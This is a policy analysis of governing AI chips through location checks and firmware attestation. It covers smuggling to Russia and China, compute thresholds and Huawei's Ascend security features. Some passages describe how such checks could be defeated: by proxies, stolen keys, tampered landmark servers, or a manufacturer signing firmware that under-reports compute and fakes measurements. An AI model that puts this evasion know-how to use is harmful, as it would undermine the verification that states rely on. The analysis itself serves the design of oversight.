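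Suppose NM-Tech got 90 nm working at Fab-200 and made only AI chips there. A 200-millimetre wafer holds about 21 of these dies. With perfect yield, 15,000 wafers a month would give 3.8 million dies a year, with as many transistors as 84,000 A100s. That is about 27,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. With the defect density from the earlier example of a Chinese phone chip, only 11% of the dies would work, and the total would fall to about 3,000 H100-equivalents. A mature 90 nm process should yield more, as would smaller dies, though the designer would have to connect more of them.

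The number of chips does not rule the idea out, but power is a bigger problem. The 27,000 H100-equivalents would draw about a gigawatt, compared with 34 megawatts for the A100s. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $440 million a year. Buying 27,000 H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $800 million, so within two years the electricity alone would cost more than the H100s.

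The calculation also understates the old process's disadvantage by treating 45 dies as one. Data that an A100 moves a few millimetres across its silicon would have to travel between packages, which takes more time and much more energy per bit. The dies would also need high-bandwidth memory, which Russia does not make. An old process is adequate for a drone or a missile, where a small model runs on one modest chip, but not for training a large model.

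### Iran and North Korea

Iran's chipmaking takes place mostly in university laboratories, and its AI ambitions depend on imported processors. The Simorgh supercomputer at Amirkabir University in Tehran, which the government presented as a national achievement in 2021, had a stated speed of 0.56 petaflops. If that refers to the 64-bit arithmetic usual for supercomputers, fewer than 20 H100s would match it. The total number of AI chips in Iran is not publicly known.

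Iran's official AI plans go far beyond what its hardware can support. A 2024 national strategy aims to make Iran one of the world's ten leading countries in AI by 2032. In 2025 the government showed a prototype of a national AI platform that uses open-source models and is meant to keep working when Iran is cut off from the global internet. Open models suit Iran because others have already trained them, so it needs only enough chips to run or adapt them.

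North Korea is further behind. Its best-documented chip plant is a pilot line in Pyongyang from the 1980s, which reportedly printed features of about 3,000 nm. At that scale, a transistor takes up roughly a thousand times the area it would at 90 nm. The country has AI researchers, some at Kim Il Sung University, and its stated priorities are military. Kim Jong Un oversaw tests of AI-equipped attack drones in March 2025 and later that year called for faster development of AI for drones. Such drones can use small commercial chips far below any plausible compute threshold, so an agreement on large training runs would not affect them.

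### Imported Western chips

Russia's largest known AI systems date from before the sanctions. In 2021, Sberbank and Yandex, a Russian search company, had four supercomputers with a total of about 4,600 A100s, equivalent to roughly 1,400 H100s. Sberbank now uses a mix of stockpiled Western GPUs, Chinese alternatives and some Russian hardware, according to *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* in Tom's Hardware.

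Using customs data, the Finnish broadcaster Yle found that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million of Nvidia products since the invasion began, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*. At €30,000 each, €100 million would buy about 3,300 H100s. These shipments probably contained fewer, since they included other products and smugglers charge extra. But customs data misses mislabelled imports, so Russia could have more chips than this in total.

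More than 300 firms from places including the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China supplied the products, and most made only one sale. Blacklisting a supplier afterwards does little if it would not have sold again anyway.

Bethany Allen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published by WireScreen, describes a reseller in the Chinese city of Foshan, Runli Tech, that openly advertises restricted Nvidia hardware on a Russian-language Telegram channel. In October 2026 it offered 80 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, to be shipped from Malaysia through Hong Kong. At eight chips per server, that is 640 chips, or about 1,450 H100-equivalents, as much computing power as the four supercomputers from 2021 combined. The advertisement doesn't prove that the servers existed or that anyone bought them, but trade records show earlier shipments of servers and semiconductors from Runli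 to Russia. In November the company warned buyers that new American licensing rules for Malaysia and other countries could create obstacles.

American hardware governance would help most with this channel. If a B300 had to respond to a landmark server, its owner could not easily claim it was in Malaysia when it was in Moscow. Chips already in Russia would be harder to govern, because their owners have no reason to install new firmware.

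### Rented computing power

A Russian or Iranian company could instead rent chips in a third country. The chips never cross a forbidden border, so customs records and location checks would not reveal who is using them. A front company that pays on time may look like any other start-up, so detection depends on whether the cloud provider checks who the customer is and who is behind it.

Some users don't even need to rent a chip, because they can do their work with a finished model through an ordinary account. That was enough for the North Korean operatives who, Anthropic reported in August 2025, had used its Claude models to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies.

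### Chinese accelerators

Russia openly wants Chinese AI chips. During Vladimir Putin's visit to China in May 2026, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said the bank hoped to use them for GigaChat, as Bryanski reported for Reuters. Gref did not say which ones. In September he said Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and blamed limited computing capacity (Говорит Москва's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ* (2026)). That estimate seems generous to Russia, given that his company makes GigaChat, and Allen writes that Russia is not developing frontier models at all. Both accounts are consistent with a chip shortage in Russia.

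None of these reports documents a completed sale of Ascend chips to Russia or a firm offer from Huawei, but the Russian market does seem to be preparing for Chinese hardware. Integrated systems with Chinese GPUs may go on sale in Russia in 2027, though the industry does not yet expect them to replace Nvidia on a large scale, according to Ведомости's *ПАКи с китайскими GPU могут выйти на российский рынок в 2027 году* (2026). CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* compares the Chinese options for Russian companies, which it describes as severely short of chips.

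The main obstacle is supply. ByteDance alone ordered $5.6 billion of Ascend 950PRs this year (Tom's Hardware), and Chinese makers raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50% over two months in the summer (CNews). Putin and Xi Jinping signed a declaration in May calling for closer cooperation on AI, but it does not give Sberbank priority over Huawei's other customers.

There is no comparable public evidence of Ascend sales or offers to Iran or North Korea. In a 2020 indictment, American prosecutors accused Huawei of hiding business in both countries, which the company denied. Selling accelerators to North Korea would break a 2017 UN ban, which China voted for, on exporting electrical equipment and machinery to the country. Enforcement has weakened because Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's expert monitoring panel in 2024.

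Even a small allocation would matter to these buyers. Ten thousand Ascend 950s, about 1% of the number Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, are equivalent to about 5,000 H100s and have more than three times the computing power of Russia's four supercomputers from 2021. An American landmark server could not check where those chips were, so a US–China agreement would need its own rule on re-exports, with Beijing responsible for tracing what Huawei sells.

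## Whether governing only Western-designed chips is worthwhile

Whether governing only Western-designed chips is worthwhile depends on the purpose of the rules, which the US government has not settled. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) notes that American controls could be meant to cap China's AI capability, slow its progress, or merely influence how it develops.

The main possible aims of governing chip hardware are enforcing export rules, keeping the American lead over China, and keeping every actor below a fixed compute threshold. Leaving out Chinese chips doesn't weaken export enforcement and, for now, barely affects the American lead. But it makes a compute threshold much harder to enforce, unless the threshold is very high.

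### Enforcing export rules

American export rules on AI chips apply to chips already subject to American law, so leaving Huawei's chips out of hardware governance doesn't weaken those rules. The value of a governance feature here depends on how much smuggling it could expose.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Two alleged cases make up about nine-tenths of known diversion. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia later found at Megaspeed's sites. Location checks suit cases like these, where thousands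 of chips declared in one country may be running in another.

Nvidia already has software that can report which country a chip is in, but Tang and Tran say it seems to work only on Blackwell-class chips. Those chips may still have made up most of the computing power smuggled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about half the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells, each with the computing power of about 2.5 H100s. They would account for roughly 340,000 of the year's 480,000 smuggled H100-equivalents.

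The owner of a smuggled chip could refuse to run the location-checking software, and the chip would then stop reporting. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that a missing report proves little, because cloud companies leave some chips switched off and some data centres have no internet connection. Members of Tang and Tran's working group accept that location checks won't stop diversion, but value them for helping a small enforcement agency decide where to look first, which seems a good enough reason to have them.

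### Keeping a lead over China

The relevant figure for this aim is China's share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's production estimates imply that Chinese firms will make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. Rules on Western-designed chips could therefore cover more than 95% of new AI compute, even before counting chips from Google, Amazon and AMD.

They would reach that much only if they also applied inside the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute and that Google alone owns about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. A rule that covers only exports, like the Chip Security Act, would leave out most of the American companies' chips. This is not a problem if the aim is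 to keep a lead, since the United States has no reason to restrain its own companies for that purpose.

Washington's licensing decisions affect the lead more than Huawei's production does. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 licensing policy could let Chinese buyers purchase nearly a million H200s, which would have more computing power than all the chips Huawei makes this year. Although the H200 is an older chip, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of its generation, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Nvidia's location software apparently doesn't cover that generation, so Washington can't yet use the software to check the best chips it allows into China.

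The chip shortage appears to be holding Chinese labs back. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors, but blames immature Chinese chip software and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers) as well as export controls. Funding is also a factor. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

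Even a very large lead in hardware gives only a fairly short lead in models. Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much compute as Huawei this year, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. Chinese labs can narrow the gap with rented chips, smuggled chips, distillation and better algorithms.

### How much of China's compute runs on Chinese chips

How far Western-only rules restrain China depends on how much of China's own compute runs on chips the rules would miss, not on China's small share of world compute. The share the rules would miss differs between new chips and chips already in use.

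The best figures for new chips come from the market research firm IDC. In 2025, Chinese suppliers shipped 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI accelerators sold in China, or 41%, while Nvidia had 55% and AMD 4% (The Decoder, *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share fell to 34%, with 678,000 chips, and Huawei's reached 28%, with 572,000 (TechNode, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). If AMD kept its 4%, Chinese firms supplied about 62% of the market. Li also puts the domestic share above half (*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, 2026). Analysts quoted by Tom's Hardware expect that share to rise much further (*China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

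IDC counts chips, but chips differ widely in speed. At Epoch AI's average for 2026, Huawei's 572,000 chips would have the computing power of about 340,000 H100s. IDC's reported figures do not break down Nvidia's 678,000 chips by model. If they were all H200s, they would have twice the computing power of Huawei's chips. If they were all H20s, a slower model that Nvidia designed for China, they would have less than a third of the computing power of Huawei's.

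In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up every source it can find for chips already in use.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Share of chips inside China | Share including rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 50% | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 25% | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 25% | 16% |
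| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | – | 36% |

The total is 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese AI services need, is nearly the same. The share of Chinese designs is less certain than the total. If Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling is right, they make up 45% of the chips inside China, or only 31% at the top of Epoch's range. Many of the Chinese-designed chips also contain TSMC dies and foreign memory.

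So Western-only rules could still reach about half the AI compute inside China and two-thirds of what Chinese companies can use. They reach an even larger share of the compute used to train frontier models, where Li finds that Nvidia still dominates. Epoch AI's study of Chinese compute covered 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware.

Renting may increase China's dependence on Western chips for a while. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports a forecast that Chinese companies' access to foreign cloud compute will grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk doubts that these companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of delays over long distances. That objection seems weak, because a training run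 needs fast links between the chips, but the link to the engineers can be slow.

### Keeping everyone below a compute threshold

A threshold is an absolute limit, so it matters whether Huawei makes enough compute for one prohibited training run, not that Nvidia makes 25 times as much as Huawei.

The computation in a run is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed the run achieves (its utilisation), times its length. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. For 100,000 H100s at 35% utilisation over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

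100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 operations

Epoch AI estimates that the average Ascend chip in 2026 is equivalent to about 0.59 of an H100. Huawei would therefore need about 170,000 average chips for this run, or 11% of its 2026 output. Whether that would defeat an agreement depends on the agreement's threshold.

| Threshold in operations | H100-equivalents for a 90-day run | Average Ascend chips | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
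|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (used in the EU's AI Act) | 3,700 | 6,300 | 0.4% |
| 10^26 (used in California's frontier AI law) | 37,000 | 63,000 | 4% |
| 2.7 × 10^26 | 100,000 | 170,000 | 11% |
| 10^27 | 370,000 | 630,000 | 42% |
| 10^28 | 3.7 million | 6.3 million | 420% |

In the European and Californian laws, these thresholds help determine which developers have extra duties, and neither law bans a training run for exceeding them. But an international limit near these thresholds would have to cover Ascend chips. If the limit were 10^28 operations, leaving Ascend out would matter little for several years.

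Half of Huawei's 2026 total consists of 950PRs, which are less suited to training because their memory is slow. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, which could easily halve utilisation. The next table shows how much of each year's supply the 2.7 × 10^26 run would take if these problems were severe.

| Chips from Huawei's 2026 output | H100-equivalents | Share needed at 35% utilisation | Share needed at 17.5% |
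|---|---|---|---|
| All | 880,000 | 11% | 23% |
| All except the 950PR | 490,000 | 20% | 41% |
| Only those with Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 83% | More than all of them |

Even in the last case, Huawei could finish the run by extending it from 90 days to 150. Excluding the 950PR is probably also too strict. In the main stage of training, a chip processes long stretches of text at once, much as it does when reading a prompt, which is the work Huawei designed the 950PR for. Its slow memory is a bigger handicap in reinforcement learning, where the model must generate many answers, but a lab could give the generation to chips with faster memory.

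The memory and software problems therefore make a prohibited run slower and more expensive, but they don't rule it out. The greater doubt is whether a Chinese lab can keep so many Ascends working together for months. DeepSeek's R2 run on Ascends failed, and Meituan's reported success used only 50,000 domestic chips.

One existing Huawei site is nearly big enough to cross the threshold. If Huawei devoted its whole Horinger campus, which Cottier and Bye put at 81,000 H100-equivalents, to one run at 35% utilisation, it would reach 2.7 × 10^26 operations in about 111 days. Colossus 2, with 14 times the capacity, would need about eight days. That difference can reassure a government that wants a lead, but not one that wants to keep everyone below the threshold.

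### The case for starting with Western chips

The most obvious argument for governing only Western-designed chips is that they provide nearly all new AI compute. Starting with Nvidia would bring millions of chips under governance without waiting for Beijing to agree. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that supports export controls, wants the United States to strengthen them with better enforcement and technical measures.

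*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, replies that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. It argues that smuggling is widespread, that developers can improve models through better algorithms, and that a country can gain more from spreading AI through its economy than from having the largest model. The point about algorithms is good over the long run, but efficient labs still want more chips. As Chatham House accepts, export controls limit the compute available to Chinese companies.

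Supporters also argue that the United States has leverage, because Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips and American officials can attach conditions to the export licences. The January licensing policy already requires exporters to identify remote users and prevent unauthorised access. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues for keeping the export controls because Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia, which means that Chinese buyers have no equal alternative.

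Tang and Tran warn that using the leverage may weaken it. Every new monitoring condition gives Beijing another reason to replace American chips, and once it has done so, the conditions will have no chips to apply to. They also doubt that American officials can check compliance with the licence conditions once the chips are in China. A feature on the chip would help officials locate it but not identify who is using it.

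Finally, governing Western chips could provide a working precedent. Nobody has yet run a location system across millions of chips, and it would be easier to learn how on chips whose designer has to cooperate. CSIS cites estimates of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers. These costs are small compared with the more than $500 million it takes to design an advanced AI chip.

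CSIS is more worried that a state could easily fool location checks with proxies and artificial delays. Those tricks mostly fail against a timed check that uses a secret key, because any delay makes a chip look farther away and a proxy still has to wait for the chip's signature. Stealing the key or tampering with the landmark would work. CSIS's other technical objection is harder to answer. A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, so a chip in Singapore could be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

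A precedent designed by the US government could also make China less willing to accept hardware governance. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20. The regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could be tracked or remotely disabled. Nvidia denied that they had any backdoor. Chinese officials who have spent years describing such features as spyware may find it harder to accept them in an agreement, even if the design is different.

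### The case against

Nvidia mainly worries that American restrictions send its customers to Huawei. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Huang says the United States should protect national security but also "maximize our exports". Nvidia gains from selling more chips, but its market share in China has in fact collapsed.

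It is less clear that new governance features would make this much worse. Beijing is already pushing domestic chips for its own reasons. According to Tang and Tran, Chinese regulators have reportedly approved some imports on condition that the buyer also purchases domestic chips, under a "70:30" ratio. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Beijing restricted them. And in the short run, Huawei can't make more chips for customers who give up on Nvidia, because it doesn't have the memory to put in them.

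The same shortage makes it hard for buyers in other countries to switch to Ascend. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has postponed its plans to sell abroad. This obstacle is temporary, however, because strong demand raises the prices of Chinese chips, and higher prices help pay for new factories.

CSIS is concerned that companies that follow the rules would be burdened with audits and export paperwork, and that foreign customers of chipmakers such as Nvidia might lose trust in chips that report to the American government. It compares this with the Clipper chip, a 1990s American plan to equip consumer devices with encryption that the government could unlock. The plan helped foreign competitors market their products as more trustworthy. CSIS also notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying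 the F-35 fighter, partly because of American control over its software. Nvidia and other American chipmakers have neither endorsed nor openly opposed the Chip Security Act, and CSIS attributes their caution more to the risk of losing customers' trust than to the engineering costs.

Supporters of the Act reply that it covers only data-centre chips and that a location check reveals nothing about the user's data. Their case is also stronger for now because a buyer in the Gulf or Southeast Asia who dislikes American monitoring has few other places to get a hundred thousand advanced accelerators.

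For a threshold, the most important objection to Western-only rules is that they don't limit the main rival. If Washington capped training runs on Nvidia chips but not on Ascend chips, American labs would have to stop at the threshold, while a Chinese lab with enough Ascends could pass it. American companies would reasonably ask why they should accept that. Export-control advocates such as McGuire can dismiss this objection because they want to keep the US ahead and aren't asking American labs to stop at any point.

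Chatham House proposes combining compute thresholds, limits on who can query powerful models, and checks on cloud customers, so that an actor would have to get around all of them at once. This would work well against a Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia. But the proposal is for the United States and its partners, so the thresholds and cloud checks would not cover a Chinese lab training on Huawei's Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia.

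A threshold also has to catch runs that developers split up to avoid it. Some members of Tang and Tran's working group noted that if a developer can divide a run among ten clusters, regulators may have to start monitoring at a tenth of the size they care about. For a limit of 10^26 operations, that would mean monitoring clusters of about 3,700 H100-equivalents, and Huawei makes enough chips in a year for more than 200 such clusters.

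### When leaving Chinese chips out becomes decisive

The gap becomes much more serious if dangerous models need less compute. Suppose better algorithms cut the requirement for some capability from 2.7 × 10^26 operations to a tenth of that. About 17,000 average Ascend chips, just over 1% of Huawei's 2026 output, could then perform those operations in 90 days. Such a cluster would also be harder to find. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger's four AI buildings can supply 286 megawatts to their computers, or about 2.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the original run needs a site of about 275 megawatts, which is easy to spot from above, while the smaller run needs about 28 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres already have.

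Growth in Chinese memory would have a similar effect. The 2.7 × 10^26 run would use 83% of the chips that Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026. On Epoch AI's projections, that share would fall to about 10% in 2028 and, in the optimistic case, to less than 1% in 2030. The supply of logic dies is unlikely to prevent this. Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all of its advanced capacity for them. Twenty million dies would be enough for ten million Ascend 950s, which together would have nearly six times the computing power of all the chips Huawei makes this year.

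The number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM and the share of finished stacks that work would be better guides than its revenue to how many AI chips China can make. Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, reports that CXMT's third-quarter revenue was 613% higher than a year earlier. But the company credits higher memory prices as well as higher output, and most of its sales are of ordinary memory.

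Successful enforcement would also make the gap matter more. If Washington stopped all smuggling and foreign renting, and seized the chips already smuggled, China would lose more than half the compute counted in ChinaTalk's estimate. Chinese-designed chips would then make up about two-thirds of what remained, up from a third today.

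## The security hardware in Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei says its Ascend chips already have most of the features needed to inspect a chip remotely, including a secret key, signed firmware and a way to report what is running. But Huawei installs the keys and signs the firmware, so an American inspector would have to trust the company being inspected.

### What Huawei says the chips contain

Huawei's (2025) white paper on computing security, published that September, is the fullest public description of this hardware. Huawei calls its accelerators neural processing units (NPUs). The company says each Ascend NPU has a built-in root of trust, as does the management controller, a small separate processor that supervises the server.

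The root of trust supports secure boot and gives the chip an identity through an industry method called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). In DICE, the chip starts with a secret *s*₀ that never leaves it. It combines this with a fingerprint of the first piece of firmware, *F*₁, to make a new secret, then repeats the step for the next piece:

*s*₁ = *f*(*s*₀, *h*(*F*₁)), *s*₂ = *f*(*s*₁, *h*(*F*₂)), and so on

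Here *h* computes the fingerprint and *f* is a function that nobody can practically reverse. Altering a piece of firmware changes every secret after it, so the chip can no longer produce the signatures an inspector expects.

Ascend chips also support remote attestation. Huawei says they keep measuring important files, access rules and the state of the NPU after start-up. These measurements could expose an owner who starts the approved software and later replaces it.

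The white paper also describes a trusted execution environment on the NPU. The design assumes the rest of the server is hostile, including the operating system, the drivers and the administrator. The chip blocks them from reading the private memory that holds the user's prompts, the model's weights and the intermediate results, and it wipes that memory before working for another user.

A related feature encrypts a model's weights so that only one chip can use them. Huawei says this reduces performance by about 5%, or by less than 1% if the chip encrypts only the user's data. Whoever manages the encryption keys can revoke them, which presumably stops that chip from running the model. This is a little like the licences in governance proposals, but a licence would cover everything the chip does, while revoking these keys still lets the owner run any other model.

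### Which chips have which features

Huawei's white paper does not link these features to any particular Ascend chip or generation, and its legal notice states that a customer's purchase may not include everything the paper describes.

The clearest evidence about a specific chip concerns the Ascend 910A, the oldest of the 910 line. In *Ascend-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) report that it has a root key in an on-chip security module and uses measured boot. All four did the work at Huawei's research centre in Zurich, so they should know. They also built a trusted execution environment for the 910A, but had to modify its firmware to do so, so the chip evidently did not ship with one.

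| Feature | Ascend 910A | Later Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fused key, secure boot and measured boot | Present | Present, according to Huawei, which names no models |
| DICE identity | Unknown | Present, according to Huawei, which names no models |
| Remote attestation to a customer | In research firmware | Present, according to Huawei, which names no models |
| Trusted execution environment | In research firmware | Present, according to Huawei, which names no models |
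| Strict access rules for cluster-management software | Unknown | On the "next-generation" platform |
| Encryption and identity checks built into the links between chips | No | Planned |
| Trusted execution environment spanning a cluster | No | Planned |
| Root of trust spread over several devices | No | Planned |

Every data-centre Ascend since the 910A probably has the fused key and secure boot, since Huawei would have little reason to remove them. It is less certain which chips have the trusted execution environment. Huawei describes it as an existing product and says its assistant, Celia, runs large models inside it, so some chips in Huawei's own cloud presumably have it. The "next-generation" platform probably means the 950 or a later chip, because the 910C was Huawei's main chip when the white paper came out.

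Negotiators would need to know for certain which security features the 910C and the 950 have, the only chips in Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output. If the 950 lacks a feature they need, an agreement would have to wait for a firmware update or a new chip.

### What the certificates cover

Huawei also says that its boot firmware, the firmware in its security module and the software on its management controller have all passed outside evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international system for testing security products. The grades run from EAL1 to EAL7, and Huawei's products received EAL4 or EAL5, with a plus sign for meeting some extra requirements.

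Public reports from the Dutch certification scheme explain what the grades mean in practice. *Certification Report Huawei BSBC 2.0* (Kvassnes, 2022) covers the first code that runs at start-up, which is stored in read-only memory inside the security module. An earlier version received a lower grade, EAL4+ (Kvassnes, 2020, *Certification Report Huawei BSBC V1.5*). *Certification Report Huawei BaseBIOS 2.0* (Kvassnes, 2023) covers the code that runs next. Among other things, this code checks version numbers so that an owner cannot reinstall old firmware with a known flaw. The security module's own firmware has an EAL4+ certificate valid until November 2028 (sec-certs, *Huawei HSM 2.0 Management Firmware version B006*).

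A laboratory in Delft reviewed Huawei's two newer pieces of boot code, then spent a week attacking each. It found no exploitable weakness, but it tried only software attacks. Kvassnes explains that the laboratory did not try to disturb the chip or measure its emissions when testing the first-stage code, because Huawei does not claim that the code resists such attacks. That test used a communications processor, not an AI accelerator. Kvassnes also notes that the second-stage code permits some key sizes that are too small to stop the most capable attackers. The full evaluations are confidential.

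The certificates are also not specific to Ascend. The documentation for Huawei's Kunpeng server processors contains almost the same claim, so the two product lines seem to share this firmware. The evaluations are good evidence that an ordinary hacker would struggle to take over the start-up process. They are much weaker evidence of security against an owner with a laboratory, and no evidence of security against a manufacturer that wants to deceive an inspector.

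### How GuardAIn works

The research on the 910A is the most detailed public account of how an Ascend chip could protect a computation. It first appeared as *Ascend-CC*, and Dhar, Thorens and colleagues presented a fuller version, *GUARDAIN*, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025.

Suppose a hospital wants to analyse patient records using an AI company's model, which runs on an Ascend chip in a cloud company's data centre. The hospital wants to keep the records secret, and the AI company wants to keep the model's weights secret. The cloud company controls the host (the server's main processor and operating system), which can normally read everything in the chip's memory. GuardAIn protects the hospital and the AI company from the host and from each other in eight steps.

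1. At the factory, Huawei burns a secret key into fuses in the chip's security module. The design assumes that nobody can extract it.
2. At start-up, the chip checks that Huawei signed the firmware, and records a fingerprint of it.
3. The chip uses the fused key and the fingerprint to derive temporary keys for the session. With their help, it agrees on one shared key with the AI company and a different one with the hospital. It also sends each of them its signed firmware version, so that they can reject a chip with old or altered firmware.
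4. The AI company encrypts its model and the hospital encrypts its records. The host copies both into the chip's memory but cannot read them.
5. When the host orders the chip to run the model, the chip first cuts off the host's access to that memory. It decrypts nothing until its memory manager confirms that the host is locked out.
6. The chip checks the list of tasks it is about to perform. If the list differs from the one the customers approved, the chip stops.
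7. The chip decrypts the weights and the records and runs the model.
8. The chip encrypts the results with the hospital's key and only then lets the host collect them. It wipes the records before accepting new ones.

The key agreement in step 3 uses Diffie–Hellman. The chip and the hospital pick secret numbers *a* and *b*, then send each other *g*^*a* and *g*^*b*. The arithmetic is done in a system where finding *a* from *g*^*a* is infeasible. Both can now compute *g*^*ab*, but the host, which saw both messages, cannot. The host could still pretend to be the chip, so the hospital needs a reliable record of which public keys belong to real chips. GuardAIn assumes that the cloud company has a system for this and does not build one.

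Step 6 stops the host from changing the sequence of programs the chip runs. An AI model runs as a series of small programs, and the host tells the chip which ones to run and in what order. A malicious host could add a task that copies some of the AI company's weights into the hospital's results. The AI company uses the key it shares with the chip to compute a tag for each program, and computes another tag for the whole sequence. The hospital uses its own key to tag that sequence and the memory addresses where the programs start. Without the keys, the host cannot produce valid tags for a different sequence.

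All of this took about 2,000 lines of new code and no new hardware. That is probably the most encouraging result for governance, because it suggests Huawei could add substantial security functions to chips already in data centres. Only Huawei could add them, though, because it holds the signing key.

### Costs and limits

The protection barely slows the chip down in most of the tests by Dhar and colleagues.

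| Test on an Ascend 910A | Extra time |
|---|---|
| Running GPT-Neo (125 million parameters), 50-token input | 16% |
| Running GPT-Neo, input of about 2,000 tokens | 0.91% |
| Running Llama3-ChatQA (8 billion parameters), input of about 2,000 tokens | 0.028% |
| Training NanoGPT, a language model with 162 million parameters | 0.16% |
| Training ResNet-152, an image classifier | 0.0003% |

The percentage overhead shrinks as the work grows. Doubling the length of the input doubles the data to encrypt but more than doubles the work of running the model. The 16% figure comes from a tiny model with a very short input, so it is a poor guide to the overhead in commercial use. Loading a model also takes longer (50% to 71% for GPT-Neo), but that adds only 0.17 seconds and happens once.

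The tests all used a single chip, which is their most serious limitation for anyone interested in large training runs. When several chips share a model, they constantly exchange partial results, and GuardAIn would have to encrypt these before they left one chip and decrypt them on the next. The 910A encrypts data on four general-purpose cores, at up to 6.1 gigabytes per second and about 1.6 for large blocks. The link between two 910As carries 60 gigabytes per second, so encryption would be roughly 10 to 40 times too slow to keep up. Dhar and colleagues conclude that linked chips would need dedicated encryption hardware. Huawei proposes such hardware, called Unisec, in its white paper, with speeds from hundreds of gigabits to terabits per second.

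GuardAIn also supports only one user per chip at a time. The conference's reviewers considered this a significant drawback for cloud companies, but it would hardly matter in a large training run, where one developer uses thousands of whole chips.

Side channels are a bigger concern. These are clues, such as timing or power consumption, that an attacker can use to learn a secret without breaking the encryption. GuardAIn has no defence against them, and Dhar and colleagues place them out of scope. They also exclude denial of service, so the host can always refuse to run the chip. The host can also see the model's structure, though not its weights. Huawei is keeping the code closed, which makes the results hard for outsiders to reproduce.

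According to Dhar and colleagues, the security of Nvidia's confidential computing on the H100 depends on the chip, a secure virtual machine on the server's main processor, and the driver inside that virtual machine. GuardAIn relies only on the accelerator, which leaves fewer components to attack, and it checks the task list, which Nvidia's system does not. But Nvidia sells its system and can divide one GPU among several users, while GuardAIn is a prototype. Huawei's commercial platform, which can pair the NPU's protected area with one on a Kunpeng processor, looks more like Nvidia's. Both companies' systems require the user to trust the manufacturer, the important point for an agreement between states.

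### When the manufacturer is the one under inspection

A hospital using GuardAIn worries that the cloud company might read its patient records. It has no particular reason to think Huawei would sabotage its own chip to read them, and if it did distrust Huawei, it could buy from someone else. An American inspector checking Chinese compliance with a limit on training would worry about Huawei and the Chinese government, and could not choose another supplier.

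Suppose the two states agreed that every Ascend chip must run firmware that reports how much computing it does. Huawei could sign a second version that reports half the true amount. Secure boot would accept it, because the signature would be genuine. Measured boot ought to reveal the switch, since the second version has a different fingerprint. But Huawei also wrote the code that takes the fingerprint, so it could make some chips that always report the approved fingerprint.

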